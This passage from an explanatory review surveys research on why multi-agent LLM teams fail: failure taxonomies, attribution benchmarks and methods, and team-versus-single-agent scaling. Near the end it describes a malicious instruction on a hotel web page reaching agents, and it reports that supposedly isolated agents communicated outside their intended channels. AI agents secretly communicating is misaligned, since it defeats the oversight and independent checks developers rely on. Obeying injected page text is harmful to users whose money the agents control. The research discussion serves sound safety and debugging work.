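Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a widely used classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They worked out 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 logs with the help of human experts. To check that different people would apply the categories in the same way, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

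κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their κ was 0.88, which corresponds to agreement on 94% of the labels if two people would agree on half by chance. A language model then applied the categories to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, software packages for building agent teams. The tasks included coding, mathematics and general assistance.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
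| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores a requirement of the task, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask for clarification or ignores what another agent told it |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The team accepts a result without checking it properly |

In one of the logs, a phone agent didn't pass on what a login required, its supervisor didn't ask, and the task failed. Either agent could have prevented this with one more message, without being more capable. Cemri and colleagues also tried two repairs on ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. Clearer roles raised the share of tasks it solved by 9.4 percentage points, and a design with an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6. The language model stayed the same, so part of the problem was how the team was organised.

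MAST is based on teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their memories private, and finds failures with no counterpart in MAST. For example, a team may never discover that one of its members has an ability the team needs.

A developer reading the log of a failed run also needs to know what to change, not only the category of failure. "Misalignment between agents" fairly describes the Lisbon failure, but a developer can't tell from that label whether to rewrite the orchestrator's request or the search agent's instructions.

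### Who made the mistake, and when

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing it. The dataset contains 184 failed tasks from 127 teams. Of these tasks, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for the task.

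Their definition of the culprit is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ' be the same run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t and the later steps follow on from the correction. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ') = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure. In the Lisbon log, either a correct report at step 2 or a proper check at step 4 would have saved the booking, so the error at step 2 counts as the cause.

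Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed these cases until they agreed.

The researchers then gave the job to language models, mainly GPT-4o, using three methods. One shows the model the whole log at once. Another shows it one step at a time until it finds a mistake. The third asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. These are averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task:

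| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the agent at fault was right about half the time, but at identifying the step it did worse than guessing. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. Guessing does fairly well here because the generated teams' logs have at most ten steps. On the longest Magentic-One logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

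Naming the agent that failed is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent may act many times in one log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. A developer who wants to repair the search agent's instructions needs to know which step failed, because the agent may have done dozens of other searches correctly.

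Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful when their verdicts were combined than when they were taken one log at a time. Over all the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused the failure. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve first, though a method that always named the busiest agent might have reached the same result.

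### How far the 2026 methods have come

The better recent methods reconstruct how information moved through the team before they ask who was at fault. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe one such method, EMFA, which works in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible.
2. It breaks the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
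3. It follows these links back from the visible failure, then goes forward again and marks where an error enters, where agents pass it on and where someone corrects it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep acting without making progress.
4. It selects at most four suspects.
5. It asks a language model which repair would have saved the task.

In the Lisbon log, EMFA should trace the price from the payment agent back to the search agent and recognize that the budget agent only passed the error on. Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with earlier methods, none of which was given the correct answer to the task. The strongest earlier method on most measures was CHIEF, also from 2026, which arranges a log as a hierarchy of causes.

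| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is a large improvement on 2025, especially for finding the step that failed. But the best method in the table still names the wrong step in two out of three failures of the hand-designed team. EMFA leads CHIEF on those steps by only 3.4 percentage points, or two of the 58 logs. Newer models also don't necessarily do better. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, while three newer open-weight models found between 25% and 29% of the steps.

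The most recent improvements have mainly reduced token use. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it back through handoffs between agents and through numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. The model then reads the selected steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest, and identifies the decisive step in a single pass. In four comparisons on two datasets, CoLFA found the decisive step slightly more often than the most accurate rival, by 1.84% to 3.26%, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. One of the datasets, LongRCA, has 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps, so the result doesn't depend only on short logs. On Who&When, the model received the correct answers, which makes those scores hard to compare with EMFA's.

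A method may also score well because the labelled mistakes tend to fall at certain steps. If the mistake were at step 1 in 30% of logs, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 30% without reading the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies position as the main confound in these tests, so it reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

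A harder problem is that the label depends on which rule is used to assign responsibility. Who&When would blame the search agent in the Lisbon log because its decisive error came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead blames a later agent if that agent had the explicit job of catching the mistake and missed it, because the team could have recovered until then. Under this rule, the checking agent in the same log would be responsible if its job included verifying prices. Both answers are useful, since they show where the error came from and which safeguard failed.

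Many failures have more than one cause. According to a comparison of datasets in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one collection contains 841 errors in 148 logs, or nearly six per log. *ASCon* (2026) therefore predicts a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and kinds of failure. Who&When Pro, a newer test set that *BLADE* (2026) uses, adds teams that debate and teams that work as a pipeline. Researchers injected some of its failures deliberately, so they don't have to infer where those failures began.

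### Explaining every agent without explaining the team

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could have a faithful explanation of every model in a team and still not know why the team failed. The paper reports no experiment, but the Lisbon log illustrates much of its argument.

One difficulty is that a failure can appear several steps after the mistake that caused it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an agent misperceives something at step t. The mistake limits the reasoning at t + 2, affects the choice of tool at t + 4 and causes a visible failure at t + 7. An explanation of the last step can be accurate, as "the sellers' price didn't match the approved price" is, and still leave out the original mistake.

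Explanations of different parts come in different units. An explanation may highlight pixels for an image model, highlight words for a language model, or list actions for a tool. There is no common scale for deciding whether the wrong pixels or the wrong tool mattered more. When a system handles many users at once, developers may also have to sort through thousands of these partial explanations to find the ones for the request that failed.

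SHAP, a common tool for dividing credit among a single model's inputs, doesn't solve the problem. It measures how much the result changes when each input joins every possible group of the others. Zhu and colleagues object that most such groups are meaningless for a team whose members depend on each other. For example, the search, budget and payment agents alone can form 2³ = 8 possible groups, but only the full group can book a trip. SHAP therefore gives each agent exactly a third of the credit for any successful booking, which doesn't help identify the weak one.

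Leventov's objection that good parts can make a bad whole also applies to teams of agents. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system.

The most direct way to check an explanation of the whole team is to change something and run the task again. *Dittany* (2026) mentions a method, DoVer, that tests theories about a failure this way. In the Lisbon case, a developer could replace the message at step 2 with "hotel: 155 euros per night, 310 for the stay" and let the team continue from there. If the booking then succeeds, the original message probably caused the failure.

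One successful run after an edit doesn't show that the edit fixed the failure, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If the team gets the price right in four out of ten unedited re-runs, an edited run has a 40% chance of success even if the edit does nothing. The developer has to compare many edited and unedited runs, using a simulated payment service to avoid making real purchases. EMFA avoids these re-runs by asking a model to judge what a repair would have done, which takes less computation but makes the result depend on that model's accuracy.

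### When a team does better than one agent

This effort is worthwhile only if the team has some advantage over a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study tested 260 combinations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget equal.

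In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, in a decentralized team all the agents debate, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The results below are changes relative to a single agent, for financial analysis and planning in Minecraft. Overhead is the extra work of coordination, also relative to a single agent.

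| Team | Overhead | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Centralized | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| Decentralized | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 515% | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can investigate news, company filings and other sources at the same time. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages about the other two used some of the team's limited computation, leaving less for reasoning.

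In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed 43% of the Minecraft tasks, and no team could fail more than 2.3 times as often. When the researchers compared the share of failed tasks, the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. An orchestrator does seem to limit errors, but by much less than the larger figures suggest.

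Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The newest models in the main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year old by late 2026. If the threshold holds for their successors, teams will help on fewer tasks as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting performance explains only 37% of the variation, although it identified the best design for 87% of the combinations they had held back.

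Adding more agents also has diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams that developed applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Above that number, use per agent rose, so total use grew faster than the team.

### What the division protects

A team can still be worth using because of what it lets people control. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends separating the agent that plans from the one that acts, and giving the acting agent stricter permissions and checks. In the Lisbon team, the search agent reads web pages that anyone could have written, so it should have no access to the user's card. The payment agent has the card and doesn't need to read web pages. A malicious instruction on a hotel's page would then have to be passed on through several messages before it reached an agent that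 could spend money. Much of this protection comes from the permissions, though, and developers can apply the same kind of check before a single agent acts.

Separate logs are another benefit of dividing the work. Without the record of step 2, nobody could tell whether the search agent dropped "per night" or the budget agent ignored it. But the division also made it possible to lose those words, because each agent passes on only a summary and has to guess what the next one will need. A single agent that had read the page would still have had them in its memory when it added up the price.

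The checking agent in the example confirmed a wrong total because it worked from the same two numbers as the budget agent. Its check would have been independent only if it had gone back to the hotel's page. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures in teams that estimate probabilities. In one case, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another, agents that criticised each other's work persuaded the one agent with the correct view to abandon it. If all the agents use the same model, they may also miss the same errors, as ACE's layers would.

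Replacing a part is simple only when the messages between agents have a fixed meaning. Suppose a developer repairs the Lisbon team by having the budget agent multiply every hotel price by the number of nights. Someone later installs a better search agent that reports the price of the whole stay. The budget agent still multiplies, turning 310 euros into 620, and the team rejects a trip the user could afford. A message format with a field for "total price of the stay, in euros" would prevent both mistakes.

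Permissions, logs and checks also depend on agents communicating only through the channels their developers intended. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents at OpenAI meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. A developer who reads only the official messages can miss such contact. The contact can also make separate checks less independent than they look, since two agents may agree only because they exchanged information.
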